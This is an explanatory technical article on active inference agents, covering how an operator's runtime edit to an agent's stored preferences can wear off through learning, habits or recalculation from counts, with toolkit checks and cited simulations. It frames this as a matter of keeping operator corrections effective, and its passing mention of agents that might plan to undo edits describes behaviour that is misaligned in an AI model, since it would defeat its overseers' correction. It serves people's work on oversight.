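# Learned preferences in active inference agents drifting back after a runtime edit

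## Preferences in active inference agents and what a runtime edit changes

Active inference is a theory of perception, action and learning from neuroscience, and also a method for building artificial agents. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, which it uses to infer the current state of the world and predict the results of each available course of action. It favours the courses whose predicted results match a stored description of preferred results. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists applications including navigation, reading, eye movements, substance use disorder and the video game Doom.

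In reinforcement learning, the more familiar way of training an agent, a numerical reward from the environment defines the goal. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) stress in *Active inference* that in active inference the goal instead belongs to the agent, as a probability distribution over outcomes. The literature calls this distribution the agent's prior preferences. In a small agent, it is a short list of explicit numbers that an operator with access to the agent's memory can read and change while the agent runs.

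A runtime edit may not last, because many active inference agents learn from experience, and learning changes their stored numbers. If it changes the preferences, or other numbers that behaviour depends on, the operator's correction may wear off without anyone reversing it.

### Five arrays and a robot

In this invented example, a robot moves between two stations, one on the left and one on the right. At each step it takes one reading, which has two possible outcomes, X and Y. Outcome X comes from the left station's beacon and is the robot's old goal. Outcome Y comes from the right station's beacon and is the goal the operator now wants the robot to have. The figures are calculated from published formulas, not measured.

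A program for such a robot usually stores the agent's generative model in five arrays, each with a customary letter. The generative model describes how hidden states change and produce observations. A hidden state is a condition of the world that the agent has to infer because it sees only the observations.

| Array | What it holds | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood model | Probability of each observation in each hidden state | How reliably the left station gives X and the right station Y |
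| B, transition model | Probability of the next state, given the present state and the action | Where "go left" and "go right" lead |
| C, prior preferences | The distribution over outcomes or states that the agent acts to bring about | The relative weight of X and Y |
| D, initial state | Beliefs about the state at the start | Which station the robot starts from |
| E, habit prior | A prior over action sequences | A standing bias towards one trip or the other |

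A, B and D describe the world, so observations can be evidence for or against them, whereas C describes a target and cannot be shown to be mistaken in the same sense. For this reason, *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) treats prior preferences as a separate target distribution rather than as part of the generative model. *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025) also keeps the two apart. Other presentations list C with the rest, which does no harm if readers keep this difference in mind.

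### How preferences enter the score of a plan

A plan (the literature's word is "policy") is a sequence of future actions. The agent gives every plan a score, the expected free energy G, and a lower score is better. Van Oostrum and colleagues write it as follows, with $\pi$ for the plan, $s$ for future states, $o$ for future observations and $q$ for the agent's current beliefs:

$$G(\pi) = -\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s|\pi)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]\Big)$$

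The first term is information gain, the average amount by which the coming observations would shift the agent's beliefs about hidden states. The second is the preference term, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that C assigns to each outcome, averaged over the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan. The agent then draws a plan at random with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, carries out the first action, discards the rest and plans again at the next step.

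Suppose that C gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y a probability of 0.1, that the beacons never err and that every move succeeds. The robot then can't learn anything about where it is from either trip, so the information term is zero. The trip left scores 0.11, which is minus the logarithm of 0.9, and the trip right scores 2.30. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the robot goes left nine times in ten.

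C enters through its logarithm, so only the ratios between preferences matter. Cutting the preference for an outcome from 0.1 to 0.01 adds as much to the score of a plan that leads there as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001. A preference of exactly zero would make any plan that could lead to that outcome infinitely bad. In a small grid game, Sajid and colleagues gave an agent log preferences of 4 for a goal and −4 for a hole, so its preferences made the goal about 3,000 times as probable as the hole. This agent averaged 99.9 points out of 100. A version with every log preference set to zero averaged 50 because it ended in the hole about as often as at the goal.

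A worked example in van Oostrum and colleagues clearly separates the effects of preference and information gain. The agent stands at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which is which. The preference values are 3 for reward, 2 for neither and 1 for loss. At the first step, an arm with unknown contents averages out to the neutral value, so all the moves tie on preference and differ only in information gain. Summing the published plan probabilities by first action gives about 0.30 for the cue, 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for staying put. Once the agent has seen the cue, it has nothing left to learn about the maze, so the moves differ only in preference. The probabilities are then 0.52 for the arm with the reward, 0.08 for the other arm and 0.20 for each of the two remaining moves.

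A single action is poor evidence of what C contains. After an edit, a robot may visit the left station because the trip is informative or because the random draw fell that way. Before typing a new number into C, an operator also has to know whether the array stores plain weights or logarithms. Van Oostrum and colleagues introduce 3, 2 and 1 as an unnormalised preference distribution, but the probabilities they report follow only if the three values are already logarithms. As plain weights, they would give the rewarded arm a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.52.

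### Counts that store a probability and a confidence

A learning agent has to store its probabilities and its confidence in them. Dirichlet counts, also called concentration parameters, store both. They are positive numbers, one for each possible outcome. Each count divided by the total gives the probability of its outcome, and a larger total means greater confidence.

If the robot's preferences come from such counts, with X = 90 and Y = 10, the total is 100 and the proportions are the 0.9 and 0.1 used above. Counts of 9 and 1 would give the same probabilities, and so the same behaviour today, but with a tenth of the confidence.

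The basic learning rule adds one to the count of whatever the agent observed. If the counts are 90 for X and 10 for Y, observing Y once makes them 90 and 11, and the probability of X falls from 0.900 to 0.891. If they are 9 and 1, the same observation makes them 9 and 2, and the probability falls to 0.818. When the agent is unsure of the hidden state, it splits that one across the possible states in proportion to its beliefs. A robot that reads X while 70% sure it is at the left station adds 0.7 to the count for X at the left station and 0.3 to the count for X at the right.

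Under this rule, the totals only grow. Da Costa and colleagues note that the agent therefore becomes steadily more confident in its likelihood model, which they consider fine as long as the environment's structure stays fairly constant. The counts also don't show where they came from, so ninety units that a designer entered before the first run have exactly the same effect on what comes next as ninety that the robot gathered in service.

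### When C moves and when it stays put

Observing X does not by itself change C. To infer where it is, the robot predicts the probability of each state from its last belief and B, multiplies it by the probability A assigns to the reading in that state, and rescales the results to sum to one. This calculation doesn't use C, so an agent can infer states for years without changing the preferences its designer set.

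Learning is a separate, slower process that often runs only at the end of a trial, and in the standard scheme it does not change C either. Van Oostrum and colleagues give update rules for A, B and D and assume that someone specifies the agent's preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that designers must specify preferences in advance because active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, though they cite two exceptions. Da Costa and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement for preferences essential to survival, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. The prior over these preferences is infinitely precise, which means its total count is infinite, so experience cannot update it.

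C changes through learning only if the agent's software and settings place a learnable distribution over it. C can take Dirichlet counts because, like the model's other parameters, it is a set of probabilities. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* places Dirichlet distributions over A, B, C, D and E, but focuses on E, which its agents learn by counting how often they carry out each plan. Sajid and colleagues made C learnable in some of their simulations.

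The same rule tallies past readings in both A and C. The tally in A is evidence about future readings, but in C it becomes the robot's goal, so each X the robot observes raises its preference for X, whether or not X did anyone any good. A robot that prefers X spends most of its time where X occurs.

### What a runtime edit is, and how it can fail

A runtime edit is an operator's direct change to the agent's stored preferences while the agent is in use. For the robot, the operator overwrites 90 and 10 with 10 and 90. Without any retraining, the robot goes right nine times in ten from its next decision, because it scores its plans afresh at every step. If the program computes C from preference counts, the operator has to edit the counts, because a change to the computed probabilities alone is lost when the program next recalculates them. The edit also sets the total of the counts, even if the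 operator doesn't intend it to. Counts of 1 and 9 initially produce the same behaviour as counts of 1,000 and 9,000, but later experience changes the smaller counts' proportions far more easily.

The closest published argument for such edits is by Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*. They observe that these agents store beliefs and preferences separately and that an observer can inspect both. They argue that, as agents gain control over their surroundings, effective governance has to shift from external constraints towards adjusting prior preferences. Their simulation measures how much control an agent has over its observations before and after it gathers information in a small maze. It never changes a preference during a run, so it does not show how long such an adjustment would last.

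Ordinary learning is the threat to an edit that matters here. An agent could in principle foresee an edit and plan to prevent or undo it, and a separate literature on corrigibility (an agent's readiness to accept correction) covers that danger. The robot is much simpler. It has no model of its operator, and the formula for G uses C as a fixed standard, with no term that favours plans for keeping C as it is. If the edit fails, it is because the routine that updates the counts keeps running as programmed. "Drift back" means a gradual return, through this learning, to either the earlier preferences or the earlier behaviour.

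In the simplest case, the preference numbers themselves can return. This requires that C is learnable and that the agent keeps observing the old outcome. Suppose the robot keeps reading X after the edit, because some of its trips still go left or because people carry it there. Each reading adds one to the count that the operator cut to 10, so the proportions gradually move back towards the old goal. Anyone who prints C from time to time will see the change.

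The old behaviour can also return while C keeps the values the operator set. Habit is one possible cause. Van Oostrum and colleagues include an optional habit term, which multiplies the weight of each plan by its probability under E. If the robot has a habit prior of 0.95 for the trip left and 0.05 for the trip right, then after the edit left has a weight of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and right has 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the robot still goes left 68% of the time. A habit this strong would weaken the edit's effect from the first step. Whether a weaker habit could grow until it did the same depends on which plans the robot keeps using. The transition model is another possible cause. If a blocked passage has taught the robot that "go right" usually leaves it where it was, the robot no longer expects the trip right to reach Y, so a strong preference for Y does little to make it choose that trip.

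The hardest failure to notice is one in which the preference numbers stay the same but the agent interprets its observations differently, so the same numbers now represent a preference for something else. This is mainly a risk for agents whose preferences are over hidden states, as in Torresan and colleagues' own experiments. In the program, a hidden state is only a numbered slot, and largely the likelihood model, A, connects that slot to anything outside. Champion and colleagues show that a target over states, together with the likelihood model, fixes a target over observations. Suppose the edited C gives 0.1 to slot 1, which stood for the left station, and 0.9 to slot 2, which stood for the right. While A is accurate, this amounts to a target of 90% Y. If learning then changes A so that slot 2 gives X with probability 0.8 and slot 1 gives X with probability 0.2, the implied target for X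 becomes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 74%. A robot at the left station that reads X, and has no other clue to its position, will conclude with 80% confidence that it is in the state the operator asked for. Preferences over observations are less exposed to this problem, because a robot that goes left expecting Y will read X when it arrives, which is evidence that it made a mistake. However, a recalibrated sensor could begin to report Y at the wrong station, and the robot would then prefer that station.

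## Finding out which parameters the agent learns

If an agent's C is fixed, preference learning cannot undo an edit to it. An operator should therefore find out which of the five arrays the program updates before calculating how quickly an edit might wear off. Which arrays it updates depends on the toolkit, its version and a few settings.

The oldest of the main toolkits is part of SPM, a MATLAB package for analysing brain data. pymdp is a later Python package. Smith, Friston and Whyte wrote a third toolkit, a set of scripts based on SPM's routines, to accompany a step-by-step tutorial on active inference modelling.

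| Code | Arrays with a learning rule or count field | How it stores C | What turns learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymdp 1.0 | A and B, with a switch for D | Plain values | A switch for each array, plus counts |
| pymdp, older NumPy version | A, B and D | Plain values | A call to the update function |
| SPM | Count fields for A, B, C, D and E | Plain values, with optional counts | The presence of a count field |
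| Smith and colleagues, simplified script | A, D and E | Plain values | The presence of a count field |

Researchers often adapt SPM's solver for a new task, so a laboratory's copy may learn more or fewer parameters than the table shows.

### pymdp leaves C alone

According to pymdp's *Release Notes*, version 1.0 runs on JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, and the older NumPy code remains available as pymdp.legacy. Checking which one a program imports is worthwhile because the two differ in what they learn and in how an operator edits them.

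In version 1.0, all learning happens in one method, infer_parameters, which adds to the counts pA and pB, recalculates A and B from them, and returns an agent with the new arrays. A and B have separate learning rates, which multiply what each observation adds to the counts and default to 1. The reference page describes no update for C or E. Whether the agent learns D is less clear, because it accepts a setting called learn_D, but the description of infer_parameters covers only A and B. Comparing D's values before and after a learning update would show whether it stayed fixed.

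The older version has separate update functions for A, B and D, and none for C or E. A user can limit each function to part of its array, such as one kind of observation. For example, a robot that reads a beacon and a battery might keep learning what the beacon reading means while its model of the battery reading stays fixed.

pymdp's *T-Maze Demo* shows what C looks like in version 1.0. The agent searches a maze for cheese and tries to avoid a shock. Its preferences are 0 for no outcome, 2 for the cheese and −3 for the shock, and the demo sets them before the run. A probability can't be negative, so these are relative values on a logarithmic scale. Converted to probabilities, they come to about 0.12, 0.88 and 0.006. No counts lie behind them, and the learning method never touches them. In an unmodified pymdp agent, then, C stays where the operator puts it, and if the old behaviour returns,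 the cause lies elsewhere. Habits are an unlikely culprit too. pymdp does use E when it chooses a plan, but it has no routine for learning E, so a habit can bias the agent without growing stronger.

An array can have counts even if the agent isn't learning it. In a pymdp grid-world demo, one group of agents has counts for both A and B, but learning is switched on only for A. In version 1.0, an agent cannot learn A unless the user supplies counts for it, so an agent without counts for A isn't learning A.

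The same demo sets `use_utility` to false, which removes the preference term from a plan's score, so the agents explore only to gain information. Editing C in such an agent would not change its behaviour, and an operator might wrongly conclude that the edit had worn off.

The edit can also fail. Older pymdp code could assign a new value directly to an agent's array. pymdp's *NumPy/legacy to JAX Migration* tells users of version 1.0 to call eqx.tree_at, a function that builds a new agent containing the changed array. The original agent keeps its old values, so the edit has no effect if the program keeps using that agent. Version 1.0 can also run several agents at once. C then has one row per agent, so editing the first row corrects only the first agent.

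### SPM has a place for preference counts

SPM names each array with a capital letter and the array's counts with the matching small letter. The comments at the top of its model-checking routine list a, b, c, d and e as concentration parameters for A, B, C, D and E. SPM therefore has a field, c, for preference counts, so an SPM agent may be able to learn its preferences.

Those comments don't give the rule for updating c. An operator has to open the solver in the installed version, find the line that adds to c, and see how it treats an entry whose count is zero. The tutorial code derived from SPM multiplies each addition to the likelihood counts by a test of whether the existing count is above zero, so an entry that starts at zero stays there however often the agent makes that observation. If the line for c contains the same test, a preference count that the operator has set to exactly zero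 also stays at zero. Otherwise, it starts growing again the next time the agent makes the corresponding observation.

Printing C can mislead in SPM. If a model has no C, the checking routine fills it with zeros, meaning no preferences, regardless of any counts in c. SPM also allows models with several levels, in which an optional field called linkC connects a lower level's preferences to outcomes at the level above. In such a model, the level above may also change C.

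### The tutorial scripts can learn habits

The simplified script by Smith and colleagues simulates a single trial of a task in which the agent can ask for a hint before choosing. It reads C directly from the model and converts it to log probabilities without using counts. For the other arrays, it uses counts wherever the model contains them. The Gen_model setting determines which counts the model has. When it is 1, the model has counts for the agent's initial-state beliefs. When it is 2, the model also has counts for the likelihood model and habits. The learning step then updates whichever counts are present.

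With the second setting, preference learning won't change an edited C, but habit can still counteract the edit because the agent's record of past plans keeps growing and influencing its choices. This makes the script more troublesome than pymdp, although neither learns C.

The tutorial also comes with a full solver for runs of many trials, adapted from SPM's standard routine. The simplified script doesn't show what that solver does with a field called c, so the solver's learning code needs a separate check. A run of many trials begins as a list of identical copies of the model, each with its own C. The solver carries learned counts from one trial to the next, but an operator who changes C in one copy should make the same change in all the copies still to run.

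Forgetting is an option that shrinks old counts so that recent experience weighs more. Its parameter, omega, has a different meaning depending on the version of the tutorial. In the tutorial as first published, a higher omega meant that the agent kept more of its old counts. Smith and colleagues reversed this in August 2024, so a higher omega now means more forgetting. A value of 1, which used to switch forgetting off, now causes a great deal of it. The same update prevents forgetting from reducing counts below their starting values. After an edit to any counts, it is worth checking whether this minimum is still set to the values from before the edit.

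If the documentation doesn't make clear which parameters the agent learns, the operator can save every array and every set of counts, run a copy of the agent past at least one learning update, and look for differences. An array that the agent can learn may stay unchanged if the copy gathers no relevant experience, so the copy should visit both stations and use both actions.

### Whether preferences should be learnable

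The toolkits differ partly because researchers disagree about whether experience should change preferences. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (2024), which presents a version of pymdp in the programming language Julia, defines preferences as "immutable prior expectations". On this view, C contains predictions about what the agent will observe, and the agent acts to make them come true.

That role is a reason to keep preferences fixed. Suppose the robot expects Y but keeps reading X. It can remove the mismatch by going right. If experience could also revise its preferences, it could instead stay where it is and come to prefer X. The preferences would then follow the behaviour they are supposed to direct. The fixed survival preferences that Da Costa and colleagues describe prevent this.

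Other researchers, including Sajid and colleagues, make C learnable, and SPM's c field allows this. Learning C is attractive because the designer no longer has to know in advance what the agent should aim for. An agent in an unfamiliar setting can develop its own goals from what it finds there. Torresan and colleagues leave learned preferences to future work.

Both positions are mathematically possible, since a fixed C is equivalent to a learnable one with an infinite total count. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight experience should have, and the answer can differ between preferences in the same agent. A designer could fix the robot's preference for a charged battery and let the robot learn which station it likes.

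For an operator, the code matters more than its authors' position. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* includes a distribution over C in its equations, but this doesn't show that a running agent updates it. People can still edit parameters described as "immutable", but the agent's own learning doesn't change them, which is what an operator wants after a correction.

### The storage trap

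Where a program calculates C from preference counts, an edit to C alone lasts only until the next recalculation.

The robot's counts are 90 for X and 10 for Y. The operator types 0.1 and 0.9 into C but leaves the counts unchanged. The robot starts going right, as intended. Then it reads X once, the learning routine raises the count for X to 91, and the program calculates a new C from the counts, overwriting the operator's values. The preference for X becomes 91/101, or about 0.90. If the robot had read Y instead, the preference for X would still be 90/101, or about 0.89.

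The table gives the robot's preference for X after each kind of edit, with a learning rate of 1 and no forgetting.

| What the operator changes | Straight after the edit | After an update on one X | After an update on one Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Counts only | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The middle row shows the opposite problem. An operator who edits only the counts may see no change at first, because the program uses the old C until it calculates a new one. Editing both C and the counts, or editing the counts and forcing a recalculation, avoids the delay.

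In the storage trap, the old preference returns because the edit never reached the numbers that learning uses. This differs from drift back, where the agent gradually relearns the old preference. The two usually look different in a log, because drift moves C in small steps while the storage trap produces one large jump at the first update.

The jump is harder to recognise when updates are infrequent. In the grid-world demo, pymdp's agents update their counts only at the end of each 50-step block. If the robot learned its preferences on that schedule, with one reading per step, it would go right nine times in ten while the typed C lasted, and collect about 5 readings of X and 45 of Y. The first recalculation would use counts of 95 and 55, giving a preference for X of 0.63. An operator who checked during the block would find C as typed and the robot behaving well, but one who checked afterwards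 would find a value that matched neither the edit nor the old preference, and might take it for drift.

An edit to an array doesn't last if the program later recalculates that array from something else. In pymdp, for example, an operator who edits A while learning is on for A will lose the new values at the next update, because the program rebuilds A from pA.

Code can also calculate C without ever learning it. Smith and colleagues' script for fitting their model to a person's choices rebuilds part of C each time it evaluates the model. It does this from two numbers, the person's aversion to losing and the value the person places on winning. A win at the second step of a trial gets the full value, and a win at the third step gets half. The next evaluation overwrites any edit made directly to that part of C, even though the agent has learned nothing, so the change has to be made to the two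 numbers.

### What to check before editing

The checks below are for C. An operator should repeat them for A, B, D and E, since changes to those parameters can alter behaviour while C stays the same.

1. **Where does the program store C?** Look for counts behind the probabilities, and for separate copies for each trial, each agent in a batch or each level of the model.
2. **What writes to it?** Search the code for every line that assigns a value to C or to its counts, including setup and fitting scripts outside the learning routine.
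3. **When does that happen?** It may be after every step, or only at the end of a trial or block. An edit that has not yet been through an update has not faced any learning.
4. **At what learning rate?** A rate of 1 adds a full count for each observation, and a rate of 0 adds nothing.
5. **Is forgetting on?** Check which direction the setting runs in the installed version, and whether the starting counts act as a floor.

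## What happened when agents learned preferences from their own experience

Few active inference programs update C, so the evidence on learned preferences comes from a handful of purpose-built simulations. In most of them, researchers started with an agent that had no preferences and recorded what it came to prefer. Nobody edited the agents during these runs, but the results are still relevant to runtime edits. An operator who overwrites learned counts leaves the learning routine in place, and these simulations are the best available record of what that routine does.

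### Hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers

The simplest example comes from Sajid and colleagues, who made C learnable in FrozenLake, the grid game in which they had also tested agents with hand-set preferences. The lake has nine squares. The agent starts in a corner and moves left, right, up or down, for at most 15 steps. One square holds the goal, a Frisbee, and another is a hole. An agent that enters either can't leave. At each step, the agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. For these runs the researchers removed all preferences among the scores, so the agent had no built-in reason to seek a positive score or avoid a negative one.

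The preference counts started at 1 for every outcome and the likelihood counts at 5. Sajid and colleagues then switched on learning in stages. In 15 simulations, the agent could learn only the likelihood model, and it explored. On its first trip it never returned to a square it had already visited, and in later episodes it kept finding new routes.

When the agent could learn only its preferences, it came to repeat itself instead of exploring. Some agents happened to fall into the hole early on. They kept observing the same score there, which raised that score's count, and they went back in later episodes. The researchers describe a hole-seeking agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes", though its preference was only a tally of what it had observed. Other agents happened upon the Frisbee and came to prefer that.

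A few observations can be enough to create a strong preference. If each observation adds one, five falls raise the hole's count from 1 to 6 while the other two counts stay at 1, so the agent prefers the hole to the Frisbee by six to one. An operator who resets an agent's preference counts to 1, hoping for a clean start, recreates the starting conditions of this experiment, in which a few early accidents decided the goal.

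Sajid and colleagues also ran ten simulations in which the agent could learn both the likelihood model and its preferences. At first every square was worth visiting for its novelty, but after five trials the agent went straight to the hole. Their account is not entirely consistent, since they also describe the learned preferences as a few safe steps followed by a strong preference for the goal. In both descriptions, the agent soon stopped exploring and settled on one outcome.

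The agents learned separate preferences for each time step. In the runs with only preference learning, for example, a strict preference for the hole appeared at step 4. C in such an agent is a table with a column for each step, so an operator who corrects one column leaves the others unchanged.

Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent pattern of behaviour and keeps to it, even where that conflicts with the reward the game's designer intended. They therefore don't regard hole-seeking as a malfunction. They accept that such "ulterior motives" are undesirable when the aim is to solve a problem somebody has already specified, as it is for an operator making a correction.

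The learning rule, however, favours whatever the agent observes most, whether that is the old goal or the new one. If an operator changes the robot's counts to 10 for X and 90 for Y, the robot spends most of its time at the right station, where it reads Y, and its own experience then supports the edit. If the robot keeps observing X anyway, the same rule works against the edit. The hole-seekers show how strongly an agent can settle into an outcome, but unlike an edited agent, they did not start with a competing preference to overcome.

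### Pepper, the same rule in a larger agent

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, applied the counting rule to an agent that works from images. They call the mechanism Pepper. The agent's neural networks compress its experience into 50 slots, each holding one of 64 categories. The researchers first trained this world model, then froze it and let only the preferences change. This kept the meaning of each category fixed, so they could attribute later differences in behaviour to preference learning.

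The update rule for preferences over states is

$$d_{ij} \leftarrow d_{ij} + \alpha\, s_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the preference count for category $i$ in slot $j$, $s_{ij}$ records whether the state had that category, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Every count starts at 1. The paper uses the letter D for these preferences, although D usually stands for beliefs about the initial state. A second version of Pepper applies the same rule to a reward signal, which the agent treats as one more observation. On the lake it has four categories.

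The rule runs inside two loops. In the inner loop, the agent chooses actions using its current preferences for one episode and stores what happened. The outer loop runs between episodes and adds the stored experience to the counts, which gives the agent new preferences for the next episode.

In Pepper, unlike in the simple robot, the total of the counts also affects behaviour immediately. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a set of preferences at random from the distribution that the counts define. With counts of 10 and 90, the sampled preference for Y has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With counts of 1 and 9, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.09. An edit with a small total would therefore make the agent less predictable straight away, as well as easier to change later. This may apply only to preferences over states, because the researchers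 describe using plain proportions for rewards in their appendix.

### What Pepper agents came to prefer

The main experiments used a larger FrozenLake map, 16 squares by 16, with an extra "sub-goal" tile and no outside reward for reaching any tile. Ten agents, each with its own random seed, learned preferences over 50 episodes of 50 steps. The map either stayed fixed or changed every 40 steps, every 20, every 10 or at every step, and the researchers labelled these conditions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% volatility. They measured exploration by the Hausdorff distance between an agent's routes in different episodes, which is large when one route includes a place far from anywhere on the other.

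When the map never changed, agents with state preferences stayed in a small area of the lake. In one example, the counts for category 25 kept growing from episode to episode. Exploration rose with volatility and peaked at 50%, where agents took long paths away from their starting points. It fell again at 100%, where agents learned to prefer two locations and went directly to whichever was closer to their starting point, however the map changed.

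Sajid and colleagues link this return to fixed preferences with a gap between the states the world model predicted and those it inferred from observations of each new map. The inferred states varied much more than the predicted ones. Their published algorithm uses the predicted states to update the preference counts. That may be why random maps did not scatter the counts, although they did not test this explanation separately.

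Agents on the unchanging map always started in the same place, while the others started somewhere different in each episode, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a changing map from that of a changing start. An agent without preference learning also explored more as volatility rose, because there was more for it to find out. Exploration alone therefore doesn't show that preferences have become uncertain, and an operator who sees an edited agent start to wander should check its counts before concluding that the edit is failing. A later chapter, *Active inference preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, reports the same broad contrast between static and volatile worlds, but it also uses a modified FrozenLake and a fixed world model, so it adds little about other settings.

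Preferences over rewards, by contrast, became narrow almost at once, regardless of whether or how the map changed. Some agents preferred sub-goal tiles to neutral ones, but neutral tiles generally received more counts because they covered most of the lake. The small number of categories helps to explain the speed. At a learning rate of 1, a single 50-step episode adds 50 counts to a starting total of 4, so 93% of the total comes from experience after one update.

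By the same arithmetic, the counts in each slot of the state version would total 2,564 after 50 episodes. Adding 100 to the count for a new category would give it less than 4% of the preference in that slot, so an operator would have to replace the old counts rather than just add to them. It would also be hard to know which of the state version's 3,200 separate counts to replace. Their categories come from a neural network, so "category 25" has no label such as "left station". The four reward counts are much easier to read and edit.

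### Agents that watched the wall

Sajid and colleagues also tested Pepper in TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agent received 32-by-32-pixel images and a number for the colour of the tile it was on (1 for red, 2 for green). In the volatile condition, the floor switched between its original layout and a random one every 10 steps. The settings list three agents for this environment, which is far too few to estimate how often a given preference forms.

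The agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls. This happened with both state and reward preferences, and agents that started beside a wall stayed there. The researchers attribute this to fast accumulation of counts for grey walls, a small number of possible states, and a world model that predicted the room well. The walls also stayed the same when the floor changed.

A learned preference for walls is a harder case for an edit than a preference for the hole. An agent can avoid a hole once it prefers something else, but in a small room some wall is probably in view wherever it goes. If an operator edited such an agent to prefer green tiles, it could behave correctly by walking to a green tile and still collect evidence for walls on the way.

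The researchers consider Pepper inappropriate wherever someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, such as in autonomous vehicles. They argue that letting the agent form its own preferences gives up "the only clear communication channel" through which a designer can set its goals. Anyone who did use Pepper in such a setting would have to establish precise preferences under supervision, which means building up a large count for the right outcome. A runtime edit would briefly let the designer set the agent's goals again, but the learning routine would keep changing the same counts.

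### Preferences with a five-episode memory

In the main experiments, the agents kept old counts permanently. Sajid and colleagues also tested a version on FrozenLake, with five agents, in which preferences lasted five episodes before newer ones replaced them.

Even on an unchanging map, these agents learned and unlearned preferences. In the published example, their preference slowly shifted from category 24 to category 11. Their preferences were more spread out overall, and uncertainty spiked as the window overwrote old preferences. The agents also explored more consistently. Their exploration rose slightly with volatility and did not drop when the map changed at every step.

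This is the clearest case in these experiments of one learned preference replacing another. The researchers do not report an agent recovering a preference that someone had removed, so this is not a case of drift back. It does show that an agent can lose a preference without an operator's intervention or a change in the world, when the program discards the counts that supported it.

An edit stored among those counts would expire in the same way. With episodes of 50 steps, it would last at most 250 steps, however large the edited counts were. Its influence could last longer if the agent pursued Y throughout the window, because its newer counts would then be mostly of Y. If the agent kept observing X during those episodes, the newer counts would favour X more than the operator intended.

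### Nore, which keeps preferences moving

Under Pepper's rule, agents increasingly prefer familiar things. Nore (short for non-reinforced preference learning), a later mechanism, keeps preferences from settling this way. It uses a similar agent and also freezes the world model.

After each episode, Nore takes a random 30% of the agent's real experiences and mixes them with imagined ones generated by the world model. It passes these memories through two neural networks. One acts as a filter, a form of selective attention, and the other controls what the preferences retain. Training adjusts the networks to maximise the entropy of the preferences, which means spreading them more evenly. For each memory, the preferences then change by

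$$P(s) \leftarrow \beta\, P(s) + \alpha\, w$$

where $w$ is the networks' output and $\beta$, the memory trace, sets how much of the old preference survives.

On a static FrozenLake, a Pepper agent kept strengthening the same preferences, while a Nore agent was still forming new ones in the last of its 50 episodes. Nore agents explored more at 50% and 75% volatility, and at 100% they did not settle on two favourite locations as Pepper agents had. The comparison of preferences covers only one agent of each type, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how much agents differ.

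Each memory a Nore agent processed after an edit would multiply the edited values' contribution by $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.99, the roughly 30 real memories from a 100-step episode would reduce that contribution to 74% of its original size, and ten episodes would reduce it to 5%. Imagined memories would speed up the decay. The decay happens whatever the agent observes, even if it never encounters the old outcome, so the edit would last only if the networks kept producing the same preference.

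The pull towards even preferences could also mislead an operator. If X and Y were the only outcomes and an edit had cut the preference for X from 0.9 to 0.1, this pull would raise it back towards 0.5. At first, that would look like a return to the original preference. To tell the two apart, the operator would have to see whether the preference for X levelled off near 0.5 or rose well above it.

### Learning that waits for a surprise

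Miyano and Shiono (2026), in *Chaotic Itinerancy in Collective Behaviour Emerging from Active Inference*, simulated small groups in a theatre workshop. Each agent has preferences over trust, empowerment and stamina. Its preferences change when empowerment overshoots while trust is sufficient, and the change persists after the disturbance ends.

Miyano and Shiono built persistence into the model because they wanted to represent people who cross a threshold in a workshop and stay changed, so the result doesn't show that learned preferences last in general. But the gate matters for anyone monitoring an edit, because gated preferences could stay still for a long time and then jump after one large surprise. A month without such a surprise would be a weak test of the edit. An operator who saw the jump might also mistake it for the storage trap, although that would have appeared at the first recalculation.

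Preferences can also indirectly affect learning in other parts of the agent. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that weakening prior preferences can alter what an agent learns about its observations. Preferences steer the agent towards some experiences, and the likelihood model, A, learns from whatever the agent encounters. Editing C therefore changes the data A learns from, even if C itself never learns. A robot sent to the right station will gather more readings there and fewer on the left, so its model of the left station will depend increasingly on old data.

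### Changing the goal partway through

Two studies did change an agent's goal during a run and then follow its behaviour, though neither involved learned preference counts.

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, ran an agent for 64 trials in a three-armed maze with the reward always in the same place. At trial 48 they switched its preferences so that it preferred a previously neutral outcome. By then the agent had formed a habit, and it kept behaving as before, with each repetition strengthening the habit. In another run, they made the switch after 16 trials, before the habit was fully formed. The agent changed its behaviour immediately and then formed a habit that suited its new preferences.

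This is the nearest published experiment to a runtime edit, and it shows that the same change can work at once or appear to do nothing, depending on when it is made. The cause was habit rather than learned preferences, since the researchers set the preferences before and after the switch and experience did not alter them. The learned counts that the paper calls c belong to the habit, not to the preferences. After the late switch, the old behaviour continued without a break, so the experiment does not show an agent changing its behaviour and then drifting back. The run ended 16 trials after that switch, too soon to tell whether the agent would eventually have adapted.

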